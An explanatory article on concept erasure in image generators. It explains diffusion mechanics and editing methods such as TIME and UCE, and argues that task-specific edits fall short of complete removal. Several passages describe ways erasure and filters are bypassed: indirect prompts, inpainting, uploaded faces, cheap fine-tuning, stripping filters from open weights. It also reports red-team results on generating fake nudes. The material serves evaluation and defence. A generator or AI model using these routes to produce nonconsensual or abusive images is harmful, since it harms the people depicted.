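# Complete Removal of Undesired Content from Image Generators, and Why Task-Specific Editing Falls Short of It

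## How image generators turn text into pictures, and where content can be blocked

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the internet, so it can also draw things they do not want it to, such as nudity, the likenesses of real people, the styles of living artists, and material that is illegal to produce. Concept erasure is any change to a trained generator, or to the way someone runs it, that aims to stop it from producing one such kind of content. A concept here is a kind of visual content that a picture either shows or does not show, and the target concept is the one a developer wants to remove.

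Many erasure techniques come from model editing, a line of research on changing how a trained model responds to chosen prompts while leaving its other responses alone. Researchers usually judge such task-specific editing on the chosen prompts and a sample of related ones. That test is not enough for safety, because users will type prompts outside the sample, upload photographs, or retrain the model themselves, and a developer who needs to keep illegal images out of reach has to account for all of these. Removal is complete when no input and no low-effort change to the model can make it produce the target concept. An edit can pass its own test and still fall well short of complete removal, largely because of how the generators work.

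### From prompt to picture

Most research on erasure started from the latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, uses this design.

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

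The generator works entirely on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent image. Before training the generator, developers train an autoencoder. Its encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, which is the latent image, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Rombach and colleagues compressed the picture to save computation, since most of the data in a digital image describes detail too fine to notice.

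The network that does the drawing learns by undoing damage. A training example is a captioned picture, compressed to a latent z, into which the developer mixes random noise ε, a little or a lot depending on a step number t. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number and the caption's vectors c, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to make this squared error as small as possible on average:

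‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise that went in, ε_θ(z_t, t, c) is the network's prediction of it, and θ stands for the weights.

To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the network for another round. According to Rombach and colleagues, this usually takes 25 to 1,000 rounds. After the last round, the decoder converts the latent into a full-size image in a single pass.

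*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, describes what image generators learn as typically distributed through the network. A developer therefore can't look up an entry for nudity or a particular face and delete it. Yet the survey notes that erasure methods generally assume, to some degree, that concepts occupy at least partly separate regions of the model's internal representations. If that assumption is only roughly right, an edit will miss some of the target concept and alter some neighbouring concepts.

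### Where the words meet the image

The prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network. For every location in the latent image, the layer computes a query, a vector that depends on what the picture looks like there so far. For every token of the prompt it computes a key and a value. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant the token is to the location. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the location then receives the average of the values under those weights:

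Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. If the prompt describes a kite over a beach, the cells where a kite is forming put most of their attention weight on the token "kite", and that token's value vector makes them look more like a kite.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe cross-attention as the mechanism that gives text tokens their visual meaning. Editors usually target it for that reason and because its keys and values depend only on the text embedding c, with K = W_K c and V = W_V c. An editor who wants a painter's name to yield generic art can therefore work out what the matrices W_K and W_V should return for that name without considering any image. Gandikota and colleagues calculated the new matrices directly, with no further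 training, in under a minute.

Editing W_K and W_V changes how the prompt influences the image, but it doesn't change the weights of the layers that turn a partly denoised latent into skin, a face or a brushstroke.

### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model tends to follow its prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans' *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They deleted the label from a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. At every step of generation the program then computes both predictions and combines them. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the combination in this form (with slightly different symbols):

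ε_guided = ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

The unconditional prediction, ε(z, ∅), is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent z when the prompt is empty, and ε(z, c) is its estimate with the prompt c. The difference in the brackets is the change the prompt makes to the estimate, and the guidance scale s multiplies that change. Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula as (1 + w)ε(z, c) − wε(z, ∅), so their w is s − 1.

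At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that when s is above 1, the model also moves away from the unguided prediction. The images then match the prompt more closely and vary less.

The formula matters for erasure because replacing the empty prompt with a description of unwanted content makes each step move away from that content. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes this use of a negative prompt, which requires no change to the weights. Some of the methods that do change the weights also use the bracketed difference.

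### Flow-matching models

Newer generators such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX still work on latents but replace noise prediction with flow matching. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) defines a straight line between a picture x and noise ε, z_t = (1 − t)x + tε, and trains the network to predict the velocity ε − x along it. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards.

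FLUX also joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and runs attention over all of them together, so it has no separate cross-attention layer to edit. *GEM* (2026), a paper on erasure in flow models, notes that this architecture lacks the key and value parameters that researchers edited in the first Stable Diffusion models. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), older edits therefore do not transfer directly and only partly remove target concepts. FLUX.1 Kontext also accepts an uploaded picture and adds its tokens to the sequence. The picture can introduce content without anyone naming it, and an edit to the meaning of certain words may not affect that content.

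### Four places to block content

The earliest place to block content is the training data. Data removal means taking the unwanted content out of that data and training the model without it. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs reports that it filtered nude and pornographic images and known child sexual abuse material out of its data.

After training, the developer can change the weights, either by fine-tuning (further training towards a narrow goal) or by rewriting some parameters directly. Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its models in several rounds aimed at preventing sexual images of real people and of children. Alternatively, the program can leave the weights unchanged and alter its calculations while generating an image, as it does with a negative prompt. The term "concept erasure" covers both approaches.

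Filters are separate from the generator and check the prompt, any uploaded picture, or the finished image. Stable Diffusion's code includes a checker that returns a black image when it detects unsafe content. A commercial service can combine several filters. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes refusals before a request reaches the image system, a safety model that checks all text and images going in, and a further check on the picture before the user sees it.

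Any of these measures can achieve suppression, which means keeping content out of a model's outputs, whether or not the model could still produce it. Filters and run-time changes can only suppress content, because they leave the generator as capable as before. Only changes to the training data or the weights can make a model unable to produce the content.

### Who controls them

People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, so the developer controls all four places. If someone discovers a gap, the developer can close it for every user at once.

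An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and alter. Its developer chooses the training data and controls the weights until release. After that, anyone with a copy can decide how to run it, whether to use filters and whether to train it further on new pictures. Gandikota and colleagues observe that users can easily disable a filter when the code and weights are public. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that others can run its open models without oversight or modify them for unauthorised purposes, and that it cannot withdraw every copy if someone finds a flaw. Its licence for FLUX.2 [dev], a large open-weight model, requires deployers to use filters or manual review, and the company says it may check on known deployers at random. It has legal leverage over the deployers it can identify, but no technical means of controlling how anyone uses the model.

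Customers also want open weights so that they can train models further. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters, and included a base version for fine-tuning. Some models fall between open-weight and service-only. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3.1 Image, announced on 3 December 2026, through its own service, but businesses can also license FLUX weights, fine-tune them and run the result on their own machines.

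Black Forest Labs hired the testing firm Cinder to attack its FLUX.2 models, and it reports that post-training work cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. It says standard moderation at deployment could eliminate nearly all of the rest. For an open-weight model, whoever deploys it has to add that moderation. The company also says the tests could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning.

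On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, few people seem to install them. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog organisation AI Forensics, looked at the platform's Spaces, free demonstrations that run a model in the browser. They gathered the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3 percent showed any check on outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. (The count covers filters written into a Space's own code, so it would miss moderation elsewhere.)

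They then tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default on Hugging Face on 25 June 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked once, in plain words and without any adversarial technique, for an undressed version. Seven of the nine models produced a fake nude. Nine models and one request are too few to estimate a failure rate for open models in general, but it is hard to imagine an easier test to pass. A single refusal from each of the other two models is weak evidence that they could not produce such an image. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han et al., 2026) found text-to-image models in circulation that looked benign and showed unsafe behaviour only under systematic evaluation.

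There is also real demand for sexual edits. For one week Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and logged 1,081 distinct requests. An AI classifier labelled 73 percent of them sexual. Of those, 83 percent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent concerned a minor. The researchers call the 73 percent a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That may be too confident, because they recorded nothing that could identify users and so could not tell how often one person reworded a failed request and tried again.

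Within two days of the report's publication on 28 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited the seven-in-nine result in a letter to Hugging Face, and France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. The European Parliament had already approved a ban in June, which is due to start on 2 December 2026. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers AI systems designed to create intimate images of people without their consent and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. How the ban applies to open-weight models depends largely on whether a filter that the next user can delete counts as a reasonable safeguard.

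## What complete removal means

When a developer announces that a model no longer produces nudity, the claim might cover only the prompts the developer tried, or it might cover anything a stranger could type or upload and any change they could make to the weights. It helps to distinguish four versions of the claim.

| Claim | What the developer asserts |
|---|---|
| Listed prompts | The model produces no target images for the prompts on a chosen list. |
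| Any prompt | It produces none for any text. |
| Any input | It produces none for any combination of text, starting noise and supplied pictures, including partial pictures. |
| Cheap retraining | It still produces none, for any input, after someone has trained it further at low cost. |

Each claim includes the one above it, and only the last amounts to complete removal. Researchers also use the word "completeness" for much weaker claims, so their definitions are worth checking.

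### From listed prompts to any prompt

Erasure methods typically aim at the listed-prompt claim. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write it as a constraint:

for all c ∈ C_target: supp(p_θ(x | c)) ∩ X_target = ∅

C_target is the list of prompts, c is any prompt on it, and X_target is the set of all images that show the target concept. A generator starts each run from different noise, so one prompt leads to a distribution of possible images, p_θ(x | c), where θ are the weights. The support of this distribution, written supp, is the set of images that have some chance of appearing. The constraint requires the support to contain no target images for any prompt on the list.

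The constraint applies only to the listed prompts. Suppose a developer wants to erase horses and lists every prompt that contains the word "horse". "A jockey at the racetrack" isn't on the list, but racetrack photographs usually include a horse, so a model that learned from them is likely to draw one. The model can do this and still satisfy the constraint perfectly. The developer can add the racetrack prompt to the list, but someone will think of another prompt that produces a horse.

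Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, the source of the example. They erased five concepts (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and compared prompts that named the target with prompts that only described its usual surroundings. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes a model against hostile prompts, left the target in 1.5 percent of images when the prompt named it and in 9.0 percent when the prompt did not. The unmodified model produced the target for 58.7 percent of the indirect prompts. The 9 percent figure is rough because results differed widely between concepts, but it is six times the rate found by testing only prompts that name the target.

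Some definitions of complete removal cover only listed prompts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines "erasure completeness", despite the name, only over prompts that contain the concept's own words. According to *VisualErase* (2026), many existing methods still treat erasure as redirecting the model's response to target-related text.

For the any-prompt claim, Wang and colleagues offer a definition that drops the list. A model meets it if, for every prompt p,

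Pr[the image shows the target concept, given p] ≤ ε

The definition allows target images to appear with a small probability, up to ε, rather than requiring that they be impossible. This is realistic because random noise can take any value, however unlikely, and no amount of sampling can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The definition is hard to test. Wang and colleagues use the average over their indirect prompts in place of the worst prompt, which could produce the target far more often than the average one.

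A mathematical proof of completeness can have the same weakness. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2025) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and subtracts the target concept from the prompt's vectors before the generator receives them. The paper calls the method complete if the expected presence of the target in the resulting images stays below a safety threshold, and it proves a completeness theorem. Its theory assumes that a similarity score separates prompts that contain the concept from prompts that don't, apart from a small share of exceptions. That may be good enough for ordinary users, but someone trying to get around the method will look for the exceptions.

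Their formula is also too lenient when a developer erases several concepts together. As written, it counts a failure only if an image contains all of them, so a model meant to avoid both nudity and gore could produce either one alone and still pass. Xiong and colleagues also observe that the image network can reintroduce a concept after they have cleaned the text, and they add an optional detector that checks the image and triggers a stronger correction.

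Each of these definitions also needs a requirement about what the model must keep, because a model that returns a grey square for every prompt meets the any-prompt claim. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model represents concepts in overlapping ways, a method cannot achieve ε = 0 for one without affecting the others. Their proof makes assumptions about how smoothly outputs depend on the network's internal activity. The collateral damage from complete removal therefore depends on the concept being removed.

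### Pictures, noise and retraining

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator as a function M(p, z) of a text prompt p and starting noise z. A service normally draws the noise at random, but anyone who holds the weights can choose it. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) aims to drive the probability of target images towards zero when the noise is random. A model could come very close to that goal and still produce target images from particular noise grids.

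Pictures that users supply probably matter more in practice. Many programs let a user blank out part of a picture and have the model fill the gap. If the visible part shows a saddle and four legs, the model can draw a horse even if the prompt doesn't include the word "horse".

A real person's likeness is even harder to remove, because users can upload it. An editing model can reproduce a face from a photograph without having trained on that face. So long as the model can copy faces from uploads, no change to what it has memorized will satisfy the any-input claim for a likeness. The developer has to restrict the copying itself or check the uploads. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the general point that users can reintroduce, through their input, information that a model no longer holds.

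The claim about easy retraining makes sense only with a limit on the resources used. A general-purpose generator learned to draw by training on pictures, and with enough pictures and computing time it can relearn almost anything. A developer can hope only to make relearning the target require too much of both to be worthwhile.

Teaching a model something new currently takes few pictures and little time. Creţu and colleagues note that personalisation, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular subject, needs three to ten pictures and typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. Liu and Zhang describe a possible paradox. A customer could add back a face that the developer erased, using the same tool that lets other customers add a family dog. A developer who wants to sell a customisable model and promise that certain content will stay out of it has to make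 the model easy to train in general but hard to train on that content.

Liu and Zhang state as a proposition that a method has not genuinely removed a concept if a small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, gives target images a probability above zero. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, and it doesn't specify how small the weight change must be. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that kept the concept and one that learned it again from the new pictures. That distinction doesn't matter for a safety claim, because the model can produce the content again in either case.

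### Removing data and suppressing outputs

A developer can also make a claim about the model's history: that pictures of the target concept never influenced its weights. This claim doesn't imply any of the four claims in the table, even though it sounds stronger than they do, and it doesn't follow from them either.

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, trace much of the confusion to the term "machine unlearning", which people use both for removing the effect of particular training data from a model and for suppressing particular content in its outputs. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, including those that change the weights, because these methods are applied to a model that the data has already shaped. Complete removal differs from their "removal" because it concerns what the model can produce rather than which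 data influenced it.

Training on a picture slightly changes a great many of a model's weights, and nobody can tell which part of a weight came from which picture, so a developer can't delete a picture from the model as they would from a database. They can, however, delete pictures from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, but it is often too expensive for today's largest models.

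Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard formal definition. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, S the examples to forget, and U the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, so both A and U yield a distribution of possible weights. The procedure succeeds if, for every set R of possible weights,

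Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The tolerances ε and δ are small numbers (this ε is unrelated to the earlier one). In words, an observer who examines the weights should hardly be able to tell whether the developer ran the unlearning procedure or trained without S from the start.

The definition compares the unlearned model's weights with those of a model trained without S, not the images the two models produce. If a model trained without S would still draw something, the unlearned model should draw it too. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this goal "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the broader goal of matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept. They add that the success criteria for concept erasure require neither match.

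Even the broader goal has limits, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Creţu and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two without having trained on an illegal image. Deleting every illegal picture would not remove that ability. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts with an identifiable, well-defined set of training examples, and an ability that comes from combination may have no such set.

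It is also hard to decide what to delete when the undesired content is a character from a film or comic. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer would have to delete so that a model could not draw Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted images would still leave photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. It would probably work to delete everything related to comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form, but the model would then be unable to do most of what it is for.

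Their real-world example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain personal photographs that show him, such as snapshots from Disney World. When prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model draws something that resembles him, so deleting pictures by their copyright status doesn't remove a character. Because the training set included pictures of him, this example doesn't show that a model can draw a character it has no pictures of. There is some evidence against that, since Creţu and colleagues couldn't get Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a Pokémon that first appeared after its training. The risk of a rough likeness is probably greatest when the character's parts are common and someone can describe how they fit together.

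Conversely, a model that can't produce certain content may still be influenced by having trained on it. Suppose a developer trains a model on nude photographs and later makes it unable to draw nudity for any input, even after retraining. The model would meet every claim in the table, yet the photographs could still have influenced how it draws shoulders or lighting. Someone whose pictures were used for training without consent could reasonably object to that. But someone worried about fake nudes of herself would care about the outputs, and would gain little from learning that the model had never trained on her photographs.

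### Effort in place of proof

Creţu and colleagues accept the objection that nobody could ever show that removal is complete. Nobody can prove with current theory that an image generator has no input that leads to a given kind of picture, and testers cannot try every input. Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads up to 75 tokens of a prompt from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows more than 10^350 prompts even without varying the noise.

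Creţu and colleagues borrow their answer from cryptography, where researchers often define security by the effort an attack requires. They describe a game between a developer and an attacker. The attacker first chooses whether and how to alter the model, then how to pick prompts and starting noise. The model produces one image, and the attacker wins if the image has all the properties the attacker wanted. The game was written for child sexual abuse material, but its structure suits any target concept.

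Let r be the probability of winning with one image. Each try fails with probability 1 − r, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

The difficulty of the attack is the smallest n for which this reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent. For small r, that n is close to 3/r. At five seconds an image, the results are:

| Success rate per try (r) | Tries for a 95% chance of success | Time at five seconds an image |
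|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 55 seconds |
| 0.01 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 173 days |

If 1 percent of attempts to generate the undesired content succeed, an attacker with one machine has to wait 25 minutes to get it, even though that rate would look like a strong result for a removal method in a research paper.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a clean result. A tester who generates 299 images and finds the target in none of them can say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean images, and even that result would apply only to prompts chosen the same way.

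To include retraining, Creţu and colleagues add up the attacker's time and require

t₁ + t₂ × n ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time to alter the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one image, and t_max the total time the developer wants to impose. They give 20 years as an example of a long t_max. Without retraining, and at five seconds an image, that would call for a success rate below about one in 42 million.

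Retraining can make such figures irrelevant. If an hour of fine-tuning raised a model's success rate from one in a million to one in four, an attacker who fine-tuned it first would need an hour and 55 seconds, compared with 173 days by prompting alone. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues therefore want t₁ itself to approach t_max, so that altering the model successfully takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. For a closed-weight model, they want n to become very large.

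This usefully turns an unprovable statement into one that people can measure and compare, but it is easy to overrate. The rate r is specific to one attack, and a developer can only measure attacks that someone has thought of. The formula also treats tries as independent, but a person who learns from each failure will usually need fewer. A hundred rented machines would cut 173 days to under two. After the first success, further attacks take much less effort, because the attacker can share the prompt that worked or, with an open-weight model, a whole retrained copy.

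Complete removal also requires a definition of success. Creţu and colleagues found that human raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child, even with an innocuous test concept. They argue that the practical aim should be to stop a model from producing images that offenders would find useful, since it may be impossible to draw an absolute line.

### What a service and a download each need

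A closed service needs the any-input claim to hold for the system as a whole, including its filters. If a filter catches every forbidden picture the generator draws, users never receive one, so suppression is enough. A service that accepts only text could rely on the any-prompt claim alone. One that lets customers fine-tune its model, as some do, must also account for retraining.

An open-weight model has to remain unable to produce the forbidden content even after a small amount of retraining. It has to do this without filters, since a person who wants the content will leave them out. Weaker forms of erasure are still useful in open models. They can keep unwanted pictures away from the many people who download a model and never try to get around its restrictions, as long as the developer doesn't describe this as protection against those who do.

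How low the success rate must be depends on why the content is a problem. Most users aren't looking for content that is merely unwelcome, such as gore in a birthday-card app, so the relevant measure is its rate under ordinary prompts multiplied by the number of pictures. On a service that makes ten million pictures a day, a rate of one in a million still produces ten such pictures daily, which the developer may decide to accept. Copyright falls between content that is merely unwelcome and content that must never appear, because the law permits some uses of a character, such as parody, and a model that could never draw the character would block those as well. Bogen and colleagues expect that judges and regulators will often have to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, since perfect results aren't available.

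Sexual images of children call for a much stricter standard. A single picture can harm a real child, and the people who want one are unusually persistent. Creţu and colleagues point out that these offenders already break the law and use sophisticated tools, that they are likely to share costs, and that they may regard days of computing as safer than obtaining real material. They may therefore persist through a delay that would discourage almost any other user. For this reason, t_max should be very long, and an open-weight model should meet the cheap-retraining claim. Fine-tuning times are still under an hour, far short of that goal.

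The history of the data also matters in itself here. Bogen and colleagues say that removing illegal material from a training set may be necessary even though it is not enough to control the outputs. Evidence of removal is most needed for this material, but testers cannot lawfully generate it, so they have to measure r on a harmless substitute and hope that the result carries over.

### The case for layers

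If no single method can guarantee removal, a sensible developer will use several. Suppose the model produces a target image in one try out of a hundred, and a filter misses one such image in a hundred. If the failures are independent, a target image reaches the user once in 10,000 tries. For a 95 percent chance of getting one, the user would need about 30,000 tries instead of 299, which would take nearly 42 hours instead of 25 minutes. To achieve the same improvement by changing the weights alone, the developer would have to make the model produce target images a hundred times less often.

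Layers in a closed service have another advantage that the formula leaves out. An attacker who needs 30,000 tries has to send them through the service, where the developer can notice the pattern and close the account. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, as Creţu and colleagues warn, but that adds to their costs and risks discovery.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and attackers try to make them fail together. An odd drawing style might get past both an edit that targets photographs and a filter trained on photographs, in which case the second layer adds much less than a factor of a hundred. Bogen and colleagues also observe that a filter needs information about what Spiderman looks like to catch him, so the system as a whole still contains that information even if the generator has lost it. This is usually acceptable for a closed service, but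 it would be a problem for someone who had asked the company to delete every trace of her face.

Bogen and colleagues go further and suggest that suppression is often what interested parties want. They doubt that any technique will produce a general-purpose model that does "everything but X", and they treat unlearning as one tool among others, including licences and acceptable-use policies. This is persuasive for closed services. A company that keeps illegal images from its users through three imperfect layers of protection has done more for safety than one that edits its model elegantly but has no filter, and it doesn't need to claim that its model cannot produce such images.

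The argument is much weaker once the weights are public. The people it is most important to stop will ignore the licence and skip the filters, leaving only whatever protection the developer built into the weights.

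## What task-specific editing does, and the standard it is held to

Developers who want to build protection into a finished model's weights often borrow techniques from model editing. Researchers designed those techniques to correct a model's assumptions, such as a celebrity's outdated hairstyle, and chose tests to suit that purpose.

### Three meanings of "editing"

When a designer uses an AI tool to remove a horse from a photograph, the model is unchanged and will still draw a horse when asked. As Carter noted in *TRACE* (2025), removing content from individual pictures does not stop a model from generating it again.

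A developer can also edit an association inside a model. Suppose the model draws roses red unless the prompt gives another colour, and the developer wants the default to be blue. The edit changes the model's weights, so it applies to every user from then on. The model can still draw red roses, which is acceptable because the edit only needs to change the default.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, distinguishes knowledge editing, which replaces particular facts or associations, from concept erasure, which tries to suppress or remove a model's internal representations of a concept. Erasing the concept of roses from an image generator would require roses to stop appearing at all.

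Editing an association is easy to confuse with erasing content because developers often attempt erasure this way. They give the target's name a different visual meaning and hope that the content will disappear too. Two methods from 2023, TIME and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), established this approach for image generators.

### TIME

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), a method for changing the details a model fills in by default when a prompt leaves them out. For example, the prompt "a pack of roses" doesn't specify a colour, so the model makes the roses red.

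The developer supplies that source prompt and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each source token's vector with the vector of the same token in the destination and discards the vector for "blue". But the destination's vector for "roses" already encodes the colour, because the text encoder computes each token's vector in context.

TIME then rewrites W_K and W_V, the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values, in every cross-attention layer. Let W₀ be one of these matrices before the edit and W the same matrix afterwards. Let cᵢ be the source vectors, and vᵢ the outputs that W₀ gives for the matching destination vectors. TIME chooses the W that minimises

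Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The first term is small when W treats "roses" as W₀ treated the "roses" in "blue roses". The second term penalises any change to the matrix, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for W gives

W = (λW₀ + Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This is a closed-form solution, meaning that the program computes the best matrix directly, without training. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit took about 0.4 seconds and altered matrices that hold 2.2 percent of the model's parameters.

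Orgad and colleagues took their criteria from earlier work on language models. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, generality is success on related prompts that the developer didn't edit, and specificity means that other prompts keep their old results. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of editing a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Generality then requires the model to answer "Rome" however the sentence is worded, and specificity requires it to still place the Louvre, for example, in Paris.

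Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, each on five related prompts and five neighbouring ones. For the edit that turns dogs green, the related prompts include a puppy and a chihuahua, which should also turn green, and the neighbouring ones include a cat and a wolf, which should not. They generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to measure whether each image better matched the old description or the new one.

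| Criterion (higher is better) | Unedited model | After TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% |

These results are good for the first method of its kind, but they would be poor evidence of erasure, since about three in ten images from related prompts still matched the old description better than the new one. The test also only compares how well an image matches two descriptions, so it can show that an image looks more like a green dog than an ordinary one, but not that some kind of content is absent.

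There is a trade-off between generality and specificity, and λ sets the balance. On a small validation set, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 cut generality from 67.8 to 33.1 percent and raised specificity from 65.4 to 74.5 percent. Orgad and colleagues chose 0.1 as the best compromise and suggest that different applications may need different values.

### UCE

TIME's penalty protects every direction in the space of text vectors equally, which is rarely what a developer wants. An edit that makes doctors female more often may do the same to teachers. Gandikota and colleagues therefore gave UCE two lists, a set E of concepts to edit and a set P of concepts to preserve, and minimised

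Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the edited concepts and the second over the preserved ones. The solution is again a single formula:

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors on the two lists together span the whole text space, so UCE also preserves one vector along each coordinate axis. If the developer preserves only these axis vectors, each weighted by λ, the formula becomes the same as TIME's.

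The developer decides what the edit does by choosing the target outputs vᵢ:

| Aim | Target output |
|---|---|
| Erase an artist's style | The original output for a general word such as "art" |
| Moderate nudity | The original output for an empty prompt |
| Reduce bias in pictures of doctors | The original output for "doctor", plus adjustable amounts of the outputs for the attributes to balance |

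The calculation is the same in all three cases, so an edit to remove nudity is no stronger than one to vary how a model depicts doctors. The approach has nonetheless become a standard starting point for erasure. *RASteer* (2026) lists several later methods that also rewrite the cross-attention weights directly, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can run on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

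### A worked example

A toy model with three text inputs can show how an edit can succeed and still leave the unwanted content reachable. Let e₁, e₂, and e₃ be the vectors for "horse", "cow", and "a jockey at the racetrack". (A real phrase has one vector per token.) Each vector has length one and is at right angles to the others, so the three inputs have nothing in common as text.

The model has two visual directions: (1, 0) for a horse and (0, 1) for a cow. Before the edit, W₀ sends both "horse" and the racetrack description to (1, 0), because racetrack pictures have horses in them. The developer tries to erase horses by making "horse" mean cow, so the target is v = (0, 1). With λ = 0.1, TIME's objective is

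‖We₁ − v‖² + 0.1‖W − W₀‖²

and its solution gives

We₁ = (0.1 × W₀e₁ + v) / 1.1 ≈ (0.09, 0.91)

| Text | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "horse" | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| "cow" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "a jockey at the racetrack" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The edit did its task. The word "horse" now almost always produces a cow, and "cow" still works. But the racetrack description still produces a horse, exactly as before.

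The calculation is correct. Moving the racetrack description as far as "horse" moved would nearly double the objective, from 0.18 to 0.35, because it would add to the penalty without improving the first term. A smaller λ would bring "horse" closer to a pure cow but would not affect the racetrack. With UCE, the developer might even put the racetrack on the preserve list because customers want racetracks, and the formula would then penalise any change to it twice.

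Real text vectors overlap, so real edits spread further than this one. In the toy model, the edit shifts any input x by the shift in "horse" times e₁·x, the overlap between e₁ and x. An input that overlaps by half moves half as far as "horse". In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that UCE shifts even a concept on the preserve list if it overlaps enough with the target, under a measure of overlap that takes both lists into account.

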